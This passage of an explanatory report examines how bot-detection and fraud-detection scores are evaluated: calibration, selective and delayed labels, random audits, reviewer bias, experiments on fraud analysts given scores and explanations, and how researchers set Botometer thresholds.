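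Calibration is a more demanding test because it compares the scores with the labels. Two common measures are *expected calibration error* and the *Brier score*, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a group's average score and its actual share of bots, where each group contains cases with similar scores and larger groups get more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the truth, with 1 for a bot and 0 for a human.

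In a hypothetical set of ten accounts, five have a score of 0.8, and three of those are bots. The other five have a score of 0.2, and one is a bot.

| Score | Accounts | Bots | Actual share | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

The expected calibration error is half of 0.2 plus half of 0, or 0.1. The Brier score is (1.40 + 0.80) / 10, or 0.22.

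Now suppose a simpler detector gives all ten accounts a score of 0.4. Four of the ten are bots, so its calibration error is zero, even though its scores don't distinguish the bots from the other accounts. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the previous detector's. So it's a bad sign when a vendor reports only calibration error.

Bot researchers have started to report these measures. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, describe a detector that combines separate scores for an account's text, profile, behaviour and network. On the benchmark TwiBot-22, a plain average of these scores had a calibration error of 0.263 and a Brier score of 0.254. As probabilities, the raw scores were therefore slightly less accurate than giving every account 0.5, which would have a Brier score of 0.25. After the team applied Platt scaling, the curve-fitting method that Botometer also uses, the calibration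 error fell to 0.090 and the Brier score to 0.170. The AUC stayed at 0.78 because calibration hardly changed the order of the accounts.

The same paper shows how much the threshold can matter. Qian and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The final scores gave an F1 of 0.59 with a threshold of 0.19, which they had chosen on separate data, but only 0.44 with the conventional threshold of 0.5. An investigator who reads "above 0.5" as "probably a bot" would get a much worse detector than the one in the paper. As with Botometer, the calibration and threshold may not hold for other accounts.

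### Blocked payments and late chargebacks

Cardholders tell a merchant about many of the frauds it missed, but the merchant can't tell whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) calls this problem *selective labels*, because a label exists only if the system let the case through.

A company might record every blocked case as fraud. Every block then counts as correct, so the measured precision is 100%. The company also trains its next model on the previous model's mistakes as if they were correct labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* simulated a fraud system and found that false positive rates measured on labels distorted this way could differ from the true rates.

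A company can also leave out the payments it blocked and test only on those it allowed. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes such a test, on 16,140 payments that an earlier system had let through and whose outcomes were known. The test set contains 813 frauds, or about 5%, a share raised by keeping all the frauds but only a sample of the genuine payments. *SR-Fraud* acknowledges that precision on this set isn't precision in production. Recall here is the share of the frauds missed by the earlier system that the new model catches. A new model could do well on those and still miss easy frauds that the old one used to block.

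Labels for approved payments arrive late. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long fraud chargebacks took to reach the payment company Ant International. Of those received by late October 2026 for payments made in April and May, 64% had arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120.

Suppose a team changes its threshold and measures missed fraud a month later. If it compares the result with an old figure that includes 120 days of late fraud reports, missed fraud will seem to have fallen by about a third even if nothing has changed. Giving both periods the same waiting time corrects this. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

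Labels that arrive late can make a detector look worse as well as better. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) compared flagged accounts with a list of known fraudsters, and the platform later banned many of the apparent false positives in other fraud cases.

Waiting doesn't help with blocked payments, though. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the measured accuracy is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the true answer. But if the decision determines which labels exist, the measurement stays biased however long investigators wait.

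### Letting a random sample through

A company can check its fraud scores by letting some of the suspicious payments go through and seeing which turn out to be fraudulent. Manapat gives an invented example in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud models. A company handles a million payments and normally blocks any that score above 50. Of the 900,000 that score below 50, 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The company lets through a random 5% of the 100,000 that score above 50, which is 5,000 payments, and waits for the chargebacks. It finds that 4,000 were fraudulent and 1,000 were genuine.

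The precision is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. To get the recall, the company multiplies the 4,000 frauds by 20, because each payment it let through stands for 20 that scored above 50. That gives an estimated 80,000 frauds above the threshold and 10,000 below, so the recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. Without the sample, the company would know about the 10,000 frauds it missed and have no idea how many of its 100,000 blocks were mistakes. (The 0.1% of legitimate payments that Stripe says Radar wrongly blocks presumably comes from an estimate of this kind, since nobody can count them directly.)

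If each missed fraud costs $300, as it did for a $100 purchase at the online merchant in the previous section, the 4,000 frauds in the sample cost $1.2 million. Cutting the sample from 5,000 payments to 500 reduces that to $120,000. The margin of error on the 80% grows from about one percentage point either way to about 3.5, which is still good enough for most purposes.

Manapat also recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold and very few at the top of the scale, where the predicted chance of fraud is highest. The company records each payment's probability of being let through and weights the payment by one divided by that probability, so a payment with a one-in-five chance counts as five. These weights also allow the company to estimate what would happen at a threshold of 62 before trying it. However, a payment with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000, so a single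 unexpected outcome at the top of the scale can greatly change the estimate.

The sample also helps with training. Manapat describes a company that retrains its model after a year of blocking and finds that the new one is much worse. This is mainly because the old model has removed most of the obvious frauds from the data, leaving the new one hardly any to learn from, though the fraudsters may also have adapted. The random sample puts some of the obvious frauds back, with the appropriate weights.

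### Looking for what the system missed

In card payments, chargebacks reveal many of the frauds that a system missed. Bot detection has no equivalent, and neither do government payments, since dishonest claimants don't report their own overpayments. In these two fields, the only way to estimate recall is to check cases that the system did not flag.

In the earlier example of a platform with 2% bots, the detector caught 1,800 bots and missed 200 among the 93,300 accounts it didn't flag. The platform doesn't know about those 200. If it checks 1,000 random unflagged accounts, it will find about two bots, and its best estimate of the number missed will be close to the truth. But finding two is also consistent with anything from about 20 to 670 missed bots, which means a recall between 73% and 99%. If it checks 10,000 accounts and finds 21 bots, the range narrows to roughly 86–94%. Measuring recall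 this way takes a lot of work, and it takes more as missed bots get rarer.

An operator can save effort by checking more cases just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably more common, and weighting them as Manapat does. Bank of America, for example, tested customers who scored just under 20 points. Tests of this range alone show whether the threshold is too high, but not how much the system misses overall.

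Investigators have a strong reason to avoid random cases, because checking them takes time away from likely frauds. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes investigators who can contact only a few cardholders a day, always about the riskiest payments, so they label only cases that the model has already flagged. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates the highest-scoring claims can end up with a model that never learns the true pattern, however many claims it investigates. The paper proposes picking claims at random but giving likelier frauds a higher chance of selection. Britain's benefits department has compared one of its models with random selection, as a later section describes.

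Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no record of past cases, including random audits, can guarantee a model's error rate today without some assumption about how fast things change. Today's outcomes aren't known yet, so the same record is consistent with every automatic decision today being right or every one being wrong.

Deng makes the assumption explicit. For example, a company's audits might put the error rate at no more than 2%, based on cases that are three months old on average. If the company assumes the rate can rise by at most half a percentage point a month, it can claim an error rate of at most 3.5% today. If its limit is 3%, people should keep reviewing those cases until fresher audits arrive. In tests on three public datasets with simulated audits, this approach let software decide 67% to 84% of cases. Too few audits delayed the switch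 to automation, while doing too many used up the time that automation was supposed to save reviewers.

### Why appeals and reviewers' verdicts mislead

Audits are expensive, and operators already get cheap labels from users' appeals and reviewers' decisions. Both sources can make a system look more accurate than it is.

Suppose a platform blocks 10,000 accounts and 1,000 of them belong to real people. If 200 of those people appeal and the platform reinstates 140, it can report that it reversed 1.4% of its blocks, although 10% were mistakes. The other 860 people didn't know they could appeal, gave up, or lost. The gap is probably wider for milder measures that people may not notice. Appeals also can't be used to count the bots that the platform missed. The share of appeals that succeed isn't the error rate either, because it depends on how many correctly blocked users also appeal. To interpret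 a platform's published error rate, readers therefore need to know which two numbers the platform divided.

A reviewer's verdict seems better, because she looks at every case in her queue. But if she saw the score first, her verdict is partly a copy of it. Take 100 flagged payments, of which 60 are fraudulent. A perfect reviewer who didn't know the scores would confirm 60, and the measured precision would be 60%. Now suppose that she knows the scores, and that in half of the 40 genuine cases she finds nothing conclusive and defers to the model. She confirms 80, and the model seems to have a precision of 80%. (How often analysts really defer is the subject of the experiments in the next section.)

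If the company trains its next model on her verdicts, the training data will label 20 honest customers as frauds. The new model will give higher scores to similar customers, and the next reviewer will see those scores. The company's own statistics won't show the problem, because the model and the reviewers will agree more and more.

Hiding the score from annotators isn't always enough, because an annotator who judges accounts by the digits in their usernames will tend to agree with a model that uses the same clue. A proper test needs corroborating checks, and it should mix flagged and unflagged cases in random order so that reviewers can't infer the model's answer from being given a case.

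## What fraud analysts do when shown a score: two experiments

Controlled tests of professional fraud analysts are rare, and the two best ones have conflicting results on accuracy. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found that analysts decided faster but made more mistakes when they could see a score. A year later, Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Both teams worked with the large online merchant whose thresholds appeared earlier, and both tested the same three analysts on payments from its review band. Both teams also included researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

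### What the analysts saw

Each experiment had three stages. In the first, analysts saw only the data about each payment, such as the delivery address and the card's history. In the second, they also saw the score. In the third, they also saw a post-hoc explanation, which listed the six features that had affected the score most. Features that raised the score were red and those that lowered it were green.

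The researchers compared three ways of producing this list. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a payment, runs them through the classifier, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. TreeSHAP divides the score among the features by averaging how much each feature changes it across combinations of the others, a method from game theory. TreeInterpreter follows the payment down each decision tree and attributes each change in the prediction to the feature tested at that step.

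These methods often give different reasons for the same score on the same payment. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features, or between one and two of the six, while TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53%. LIME's lists were also repetitive, with one feature appearing in about 90% of them. So when one method attributes a payment's high score to its delivery address, another method might not have listed the address at all.

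### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from the merchant's records for November 2019 so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or reject each payment. They judged 200 payments with data only, 200 with the score, and 300 with each kind of explanation.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
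| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, the analysts took 25% less time and were barely more accurate than chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have been low because every payment came from the review band, where the model's predictions are uncertain.

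The evidence for the drop in accuracy is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.08, which counted as significant only because the researchers had set their cut-off at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. Part of the drop also arose because the score stage had a higher share of fraud. The published rates imply that 92 of the 200 payments in the data-only stage were fraudulent, compared with 104 of 196 in the score stage. These analysts missed frauds far more often than they blocked honest customers, so a higher share of fraud lowers their accuracy whether or not they see a score. If half the payments in each stage had been fraudulent, accuracy would have fallen from about 60% to 53%, and the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way.

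Explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, recovering part of the loss, but the 2021 paper reports that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later incorrectly described it as significant. The two experiments' results therefore differ much more on the effect of the score than on the effect of explanations.

Jesus and colleagues also gave all three analysts some of the same payments. Pairs of analysts agreed less often with the score (63% of the time) than without it (77%). But the shared payments made up about an eighth of each sample, or roughly 25 payments, so a few decisions could have produced the difference.

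### The 2022 experiment and percent dollar regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the 2021 experiment was too unlike the analysts' real job. They restored the real share of fraud in the review band, 15%, and let analysts escalate a payment as well as approve or reject it. They also used 500 payments for each condition, none of which the analysts had seen before.

The team also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because accuracy treats a mistake on a $20 purchase the same as one on a $2,000 purchase. Their alternative, *percent dollar regret*, is the share of the merchant's possible revenue that it loses through analysts' mistakes:

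regret = 1 − realised revenue / possible revenue

= [(β + δλ) × B + α × M] / [(1 + λ) × G]

Here B is the total value of the genuine purchases that analysts blocked, M is the total value of the frauds they approved, and G is the total value of all genuine purchases. The other symbols stand for the cost estimates given earlier: the chance of losing a blocked sale (β = 0.5) or the customer (δ = 0.1), and the value of future purchases (λ = 3) and the cost of a missed fraud (α = 3) as multiples of the purchase. (The published formula gives α as −3 and then adds it, which would make missed fraud reduce the regret. The positive sign is clearly what the researchers meant.) With these numbers the formula becomes:

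regret = (0.8 × B + 3 × M) / (4 × G)

If 85 of 100 purchases of $100 each are genuine, the possible revenue, including future purchases, is 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who blocks 10 genuine purchases and approves 8 frauds loses $800 on the blocked purchases and $2,400 on the frauds. The regret is $3,200 / $34,000, or 9.4%. Approving everything would give a regret of 13.2%, and blocking everything would give 20%.

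| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
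| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

When analysts saw the score, their decision time fell from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds, their accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%, and the share of payments they escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. All three changes were statistically significant.

The accuracy figures show why the team wanted another measure. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition, but would catch no fraud.

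Regret fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, but the improvement was not significant. The score helped analysts avoid blocking honest customers, but they caught about the same share of fraud, and a wrongful block costs the merchant less than missed fraud. In the example of 100 purchases, the lower false positive rate would save the merchant about $460, which is 1.3% of the possible revenue. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed the same data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* and estimated the regret of analysts who saw the score at between about 7% and 11%. The score may well have saved the merchant some money, but the experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size.

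The finding that recall held steady is also uncertain. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so true recall could have fallen by as much as 15 points when analysts saw the score.

### Meaningful and meaningless explanations

None of the three explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions in the 2022 experiment. Regret was slightly higher with each method than with the score alone, though not significantly. Analysts took about 14 seconds longer on average to decide with TreeInterpreter and 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP.

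Amarasinghe and colleagues also ran two placebo conditions, which the 2021 experiment had lacked. In one, the software listed features at random. In the other, it listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds part of the time of purchase or whether the amount contained a 4. Real explanations did no better than either placebo, though they should have if they help because of the information they contain. Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, about the same as with TreeSHAP.

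The analysts noticed that something was wrong in the placebo conditions. They rated the quality of their information much lower there, even lower than when they had seen the data alone. Yet they escalated fewer payments than in any other condition.

Real explanations made analysts feel better informed. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with data only and 24% with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27% for TreeSHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. LIME therefore had both the most confident analysts and the highest regret. In 2021 the same analysts had liked LIME least, so their opinion of a method doesn't seem to be a stable guide even to their own preferences. (Confidence tended to rise as the 2022 experiment went on, so some of the increase may simply be familiarity.)

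Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone but only 30–41% in the five conditions with a list of features, whether or not the list made sense. This pattern is worrying, although no single explanation method differed significantly in recall from the score alone. A merchant considering adding explanations should check whether its analysts start approving more fraud.

The results may have been disappointing because the explanations contained nothing new. Martin and colleagues tested this by replacing the analysts with random forests trained to predict fraud from the payment data and the score, with and without the explanations. The regret was between 7.1% and 10.3% with explanations and 9.7% without, differences within the margin of error. This makes sense because the explanation methods use the same payment data that the model and the analysts already have. An explanation might still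 direct a busy person to the right part of the screen, which a program doesn't need, but the analysts' results show no sign of that benefit.

An earlier experiment with students found much the same thing. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 102 undergraduates to judge whether a classifier was right that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 59% of the time before seeing a SHAP explanation and 61% afterwards. Students judging income predictions are a poor substitute for fraud analysts, but the 978 pairs of answers were enough to rule out a change of more than five points. The experiments with analysts found no such change but could not rule one out. In their written reflections, the students mentioned the model's confidence score more often than any other evidence except the person's details.

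In interviews after the 2022 experiment, the analysts described different habits. One stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and said this made reviewing much faster. Another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, and information about how accurate earlier explanations had been.

### Does the share of fraud explain the conflict?

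The most obvious difference between the experiments is that half of the payments were fraudulent in 2021 and 15% in 2022. Accuracy combines the share of frauds that analysts reject with the share of genuine payments they approve, and the share of fraud determines how much each counts. The 2022 rates can therefore be reweighted to show what accuracy would have been with half fraud:

data only: (48.6% + 81.3%) / 2 = about 65%

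data and score: (49.3% + 88.0%) / 2 = about 69%

The score still helps by about four points. In 2021, the same calculation showed a drop from 60% to 53%, so reweighting alone doesn't explain the conflict.

The share of fraud might also have affected how well the analysts worked. With data only, they rejected 25% of payments in 2021 and 22% in 2022, although fraud was more than three times as common in the 2021 sample. They seem to have relied on their everyday expectations of how common fraud is. That would explain why they missed so much of the fraud in 2021, but not why the score made things worse, since they had the same expectations with and without it.

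Miscalibrated scores are a better possible explanation, but they could explain at most the fall in recall, from 36% to 25%, and not the rise in the false positive rate, from 16% to 20%. If the scores were calibrated on ordinary payments, they were far too low for the 2021 sample. By Bayes' rule, a payment with a 15% chance of fraud in the real review band would have had a 50% chance in a sample that was half fraud, and a 30% chance would have become 71%. An analyst who trusted the scores would have approved too many frauds, but should also have blocked fewer honest customers.

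Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every escalated payment as correctly decided, and analysts escalated more often without the score. This raised accuracy more with the data alone than with the score, but it made the score look only slightly less useful than it was.

After reweighting, the score lowered accuracy by about 7 points in 2021 and raised it by about 4 in 2022, but chance could well explain the difference. The margin of error on this 11-point gap is about 12 points if every decision is treated as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because only three people made all the decisions.

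The 2022 result deserves more weight because it comes from a larger sample with a realistic share of fraud. It gives a merchant some reason to expect fewer wrongful blocks if analysts can see the score. Neither the 2022 result nor the 2021 result shows that analysts will catch more fraud.

### Where the saved time came from

The 28 seconds that analysts saved with the score in 2022 are mostly not time that they saved themselves. The reported times include the ten minutes (600 seconds) that the researchers added for each escalation. Subtracting the penalty leaves the time that the three analysts spent on each payment:

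| What analysts saw | Reported seconds | Penalty for escalations | Analyst's own seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 15.6 | 42.1 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| Score and random features | 56.3 | 7.2 | 49.1 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.6 | 52.6 |

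About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment come from fewer escalations, and the analysts' own work became only about 6 seconds shorter. The total saving therefore depends on how long senior analysts are assumed to spend on each escalation. If an escalation took half an hour instead of ten minutes, the score would appear to save 72 seconds per payment.

Fewer escalations mean fewer corroborating checks, such as calls to customers. Analysts asked for a check about 30 times in 500 payments without the score and 11 times with it. The experiment can't show what the missing checks would have found, because the payments were old and nobody made any calls.

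The analysts' own decisions didn't get worse when they escalated less. On the payments they didn't escalate, their accuracy was about 75% with data only and 82% with the score. This is some evidence that the score settled doubts that didn't need a senior analyst.

But fewer escalations may not be good for the merchant. Even with the score, analysts missed half of the fraud. At a regret of 8.9%, their mistakes cost about $30 for every $100 payment they reviewed. If an escalation cost $6 and were as reliable as the check in the earlier example, escalating nearly every $100 payment in the review band would cost less than letting the analysts decide. Senior analysts make mistakes too, and there are never enough of them, but under the study's cost assumptions, the drop in escalations still seems more likely to lose the merchant money than to save it.

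After the subtraction, analysts spent about the same time with random features as with TreeSHAP (49 and 48 seconds). They were faster with random features in the reported times only because they escalated less often. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggested that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebo conditions, which came last. But the analysts were apparently still reading the lists, and took longest with the irrelevant ones.

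Analysts spent more time per payment with TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or either placebo than with no help from the model. The experiment itself may have caused part of the increase, since at least some analysts checked the listed features against the data more carefully than they might in a normal shift.

### Three analysts and a fixed order

The three participants were the only analysts available for this work at the merchant's partner organisation. Amarasinghe and colleagues reran their tests with statistical models that allowed for differences between analysts, and the effects on speed and accuracy remained. One unusual analyst is therefore unlikely to have produced the results. The reanalysis can't show how a fourth analyst would behave, or whether beginners rely on a score more than experienced staff do.

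The order of the stages is a more serious problem. Everyone worked with data only, then with the score, then with explanations, so any benefit from practice makes the later stages look better. The six-second saving is small enough that practice alone might explain it. Practice could also have contributed to the rise in accuracy in 2022, although it makes the fall in 2021 harder to explain. The 2022 experiment was also not an independent repeat, because the same people took part and had already worked with these scores and explanations.

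Analysts in the 2022 experiment received no feedback on their decisions, whereas in their jobs they regularly hear about cases they got wrong. With that feedback, they might learn to use explanations better or to ignore bad ones.

Both experiments also used only middling scores. A payment that scores 560 out of 1,000 gives an analyst little reason to defer to the model. Scores of 950 or 20 would probably be more persuasive, and more dangerous when wrong, but the merchant's software normally handles such payments automatically. The results may therefore apply poorly to investigators in other fields who mostly see high scores.

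Neither team reported how often analysts followed the score when it was wrong, which is needed to measure over-reliance. Martin and colleagues come closest, reporting that in the conditions with explanations, a rejected payment had a higher score than an approved one about 70% of the time. Analysts could produce this pattern by copying the score or by noticing the same warning signs as the model.

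Martin and colleagues also compared the analysts with the model on its own. On the 500 payments in the score condition, the model's decisions had a regret of 13.3%, compared with 9.2% for the analysts. The analysts also had lower regret than the model in the three explanation conditions, although the gap with TreeInterpreter was only 0.2 points. So the analysts probably contributed something beyond the score, but the margins of error overlap, and the analysts got automatic credit for every payment they escalated.

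### Explanations written by language models

Some banks and payment companies now use language models to turn lists of features into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A classifier scores each customer, SHAP picks out the ten features that moved the score most, and a language model writes a short list of red flags with reasons. An earlier version showed analysts the score with a SHAP chart, which they found slow to read.

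After a month of live use, the bank's three analysts said that the written explanations took less effort and helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. Analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, up from 61% under the old system. But the bank had also replaced fixed rules with a classifier, so the increase doesn't show that the explanations helped. The 89% may also be inflated, because the analysts read the explanations before confirming the alerts.

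The explanations also contained errors. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators check three language models on 20 confirmed cases. The model the bank chose received 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A common mistake across all three was to exaggerate how much a feature had contributed to the score, sometimes by a factor of ten.

*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a way to catch such mistakes, in which a second language model extracts the claims from the text so that researchers can compare them with the SHAP values. This is a sensible check on the writing, but text that passes it can still give a bad reason for suspecting somebody, because the SHAP values describe what moved the score, and the score may be wrong.

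*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) reports on software that drafts suspicious activity reports about possible money laundering. Six experienced investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts as 70% complete and estimated that they would save 61% of the time a report takes. That could be very useful for paperwork. But favourable ratings don't show whether investigators who read such drafts make better decisions about whom to report, and the 2022 experiment is a good reason not to assume that they do.

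No published trial appears to have compared the decisions of fraud or money-laundering analysts with and without explanations written by a language model. The nearest evidence comes from computer security. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money). The trial included 167 professional security analysts and randomly assigned them to conditions, which avoids the main weaknesses of the fraud experiments.

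One group of 56 analysts saw the software's verdict on each email and a short written reason for it, while a control group of 52 saw neither. Because the software made no errors on the emails in the study, Bono created errors by reversing the verdict and attaching a plausible reason. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the reason from a harmless Microsoft 365 email.

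When the software wrongly called an email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict and reason missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When it wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of analysts who saw the verdict and reason got it wrong, compared with 48% in the control group, which was not a significant difference. Analysts therefore followed the software's mistakes mainly when the verdict let them move on. If fraud analysts behave the same way, a low score with a reassuring explanation would be riskier than a high score with an alarming one. The trial can't separate the effect of the written reason from that of the verdict, because nobody saw a verdict without a reason.

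Following the software was still a reasonable policy overall. Bono told the analysts that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which is a realistic figure. When such a verdict was correct, analysts who saw it agreed 86% of the time, while the control group cleared the same emails 65% of the time. Over 100 "not malicious" verdicts, analysts who saw them would therefore clear about 20 more harmless emails than the control group and miss about 1.5 more malicious ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed email can do.

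Microsoft's product normally closes emails it classifies as harmless, so no analyst reviews them. Bono argues that this makes sense because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Automatic closing does save a great deal of time, but analysts who saw the software's mistaken "harmless" verdicts still caught 54% of the malicious emails, and they would have caught none if the emails had been closed automatically.

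## How researchers and journalists use bot scores

Researchers mostly use bot scores in bulk, to count the bots in a debate or to remove them from a dataset, whereas fraud analysts use a score to decide about one payment at a time. Journalists then report the researchers' counts, usually without anyone having looked at more than a handful of the accounts behind them.

### From scores to a number of bots

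A researcher collects the accounts that posted about a topic, gets a score for each one, picks a threshold and counts the accounts above it. In the study of vaccine tweets that Gallwitz and Kreil re-checked, the researchers scored 5,124,906 accounts and set the threshold at 2.5 out of 5. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, this gave them 197,971 "bots", or just under 4% of the accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil's sample suggested that only about 4% of these "bots" were automated. If so, the list contained roughly 8,000 automated accounts, or 0.16% of all the accounts scored, and the study missed an unknown number of others.

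Researchers don't agree on the threshold for classifying an account as a bot. *Tu crois que c'est vrai?* (Berriche, 2024), a French doctoral thesis about people who share false news, gives a range of 0.25 to 0.76 in published studies. The two figures may not be on the same scale, since at least one study applied 0.25 to the Complete Automation Probability instead of the ordinary score. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) cites a study with a stricter threshold of 4 out of 5.

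The choice of threshold greatly affects how many accounts a researcher counts as bots. Elmas reports scores from Botometer's records for 834,749 accounts that members of the public looked up. Half scored above 0.35, about a quarter scored 0.58 or more, and 16.5% scored 0.8 or more. A researcher using a threshold of 0.25 would therefore count more than half of these accounts as bots, while one using 0.76 would count fewer than a quarter.

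Published estimates of how common bots are vary widely. A table in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) lists estimates from about 9% to 21% of accounts, and Karami and colleagues cite studies of health topics that found from 0.86% to 45%. Some topics surely attract more bots than others, but unless the studies used the same threshold and the same version of the tool, a reader can't tell how much of the difference is real.

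### How Pew chose its threshold

In *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), the American research organisation Pew Research Center made one of the more careful attempts to choose a threshold. It collected 1.16 million tweets with links to popular websites, posted by 140,545 accounts in the summer of 2017. It estimated that suspected bots had posted 66% of the tweets.

Pew's researchers picked 100 of the accounts at random and judged whether each one looked automated. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 to see which best matched their judgements. The best was 0.37, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 86%. They repeated the exercise with 206 accounts that two outside research groups had labelled. The best threshold for those was 0.42, and Botometer classified about 78% of the accounts correctly. Botometer's developers had found that thresholds between 0.43 and 0.49 worked best, and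 Pew chose 0.43.

A threshold can give an accurate count of bots while misclassifying many individual accounts, because false positives and missed bots partly cancel out in the count. Suppose Botometer flags 100 accounts at a threshold of 0.37, with the 82% precision and 86% recall that Pew measured there. Of these accounts, 82 are bots and 18 are people. If those 82 are 86% of all the bots, there are about 95 bots in total, and Botometer has missed 13. The count of 100 is only about 5% too high, even though nearly one in five flagged accounts belongs to a person.

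Some readers ran their own accounts through Botometer and scored above Pew Research Center's threshold. In a Pew *Q&A*, Stefan Wojcik, one of the researchers, explained that they had set the threshold to get an overall estimate. He said they might have chosen a method that produced fewer false positives if they had wanted to judge individual accounts.

However, the 66% is a share of links, where the mistakes may not cancel out. Pew's figures imply that it classified about 60,000 accounts as bots, and that these posted about 13 links each, compared with 5 for the other accounts. If the people it wrongly flagged were mostly heavy posters, the 66% would be too high even if the number of bots was right. Pew tested part of this by removing 1,980 suspected bots that Twitter had verified, many of which presumably belonged to news organisations and other institutions. The share stayed at 66%, but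 that test doesn't cover ordinary people who post a lot.

The hand-labelled sample was also small, at 100 accounts, so the margin of error on precision and recall is around ten points either way. Both figures are probably too high, because Pew measured them on the same accounts it had used to pick the threshold. Pew also checked which accounts Twitter had later suspended. Going by the published figures, Twitter suspended about 9% of the suspected bots and 2% of the rest. This suggests the scores contained some information, but many other thresholds would probably have passed the same test.

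### Thresholds chosen without labels

Labelling even 100 accounts takes some effort, and many researchers skip it. In *The Niche Connectivity Paradox*, Chang and Fu (2025) used Botometer to remove bots from Twitter data before simulating how support for vaccines spreads. The plotted scores formed two humps with a gap at about 0.5, so Chang and Fu treated every account above 0.5 as a bot. They don't describe checking any accounts by hand.

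Two humps in the scores show that the classifier sorts these accounts into two groups, but those groups may not be bots and people. For example, a sample with enough of the one-tweet accounts that Botometer misjudged in 2019 would have a hump made up of real people. Chang and Fu also misread the raw score as the likelihood that an account is a bot.

Karami and colleagues collected tweets from 2011 to 2021 that supported false claims about cancer, and got Botometer scores for about two-thirds of the 96,836 accounts that had posted them. They counted the bots at 16 thresholds, from 2.5 to 4 out of 5 in steps of 0.1, and averaged the results instead of choosing one threshold. On average, 48.5% of the accounts were classified as bots, and they produced 59.1% of the activity.

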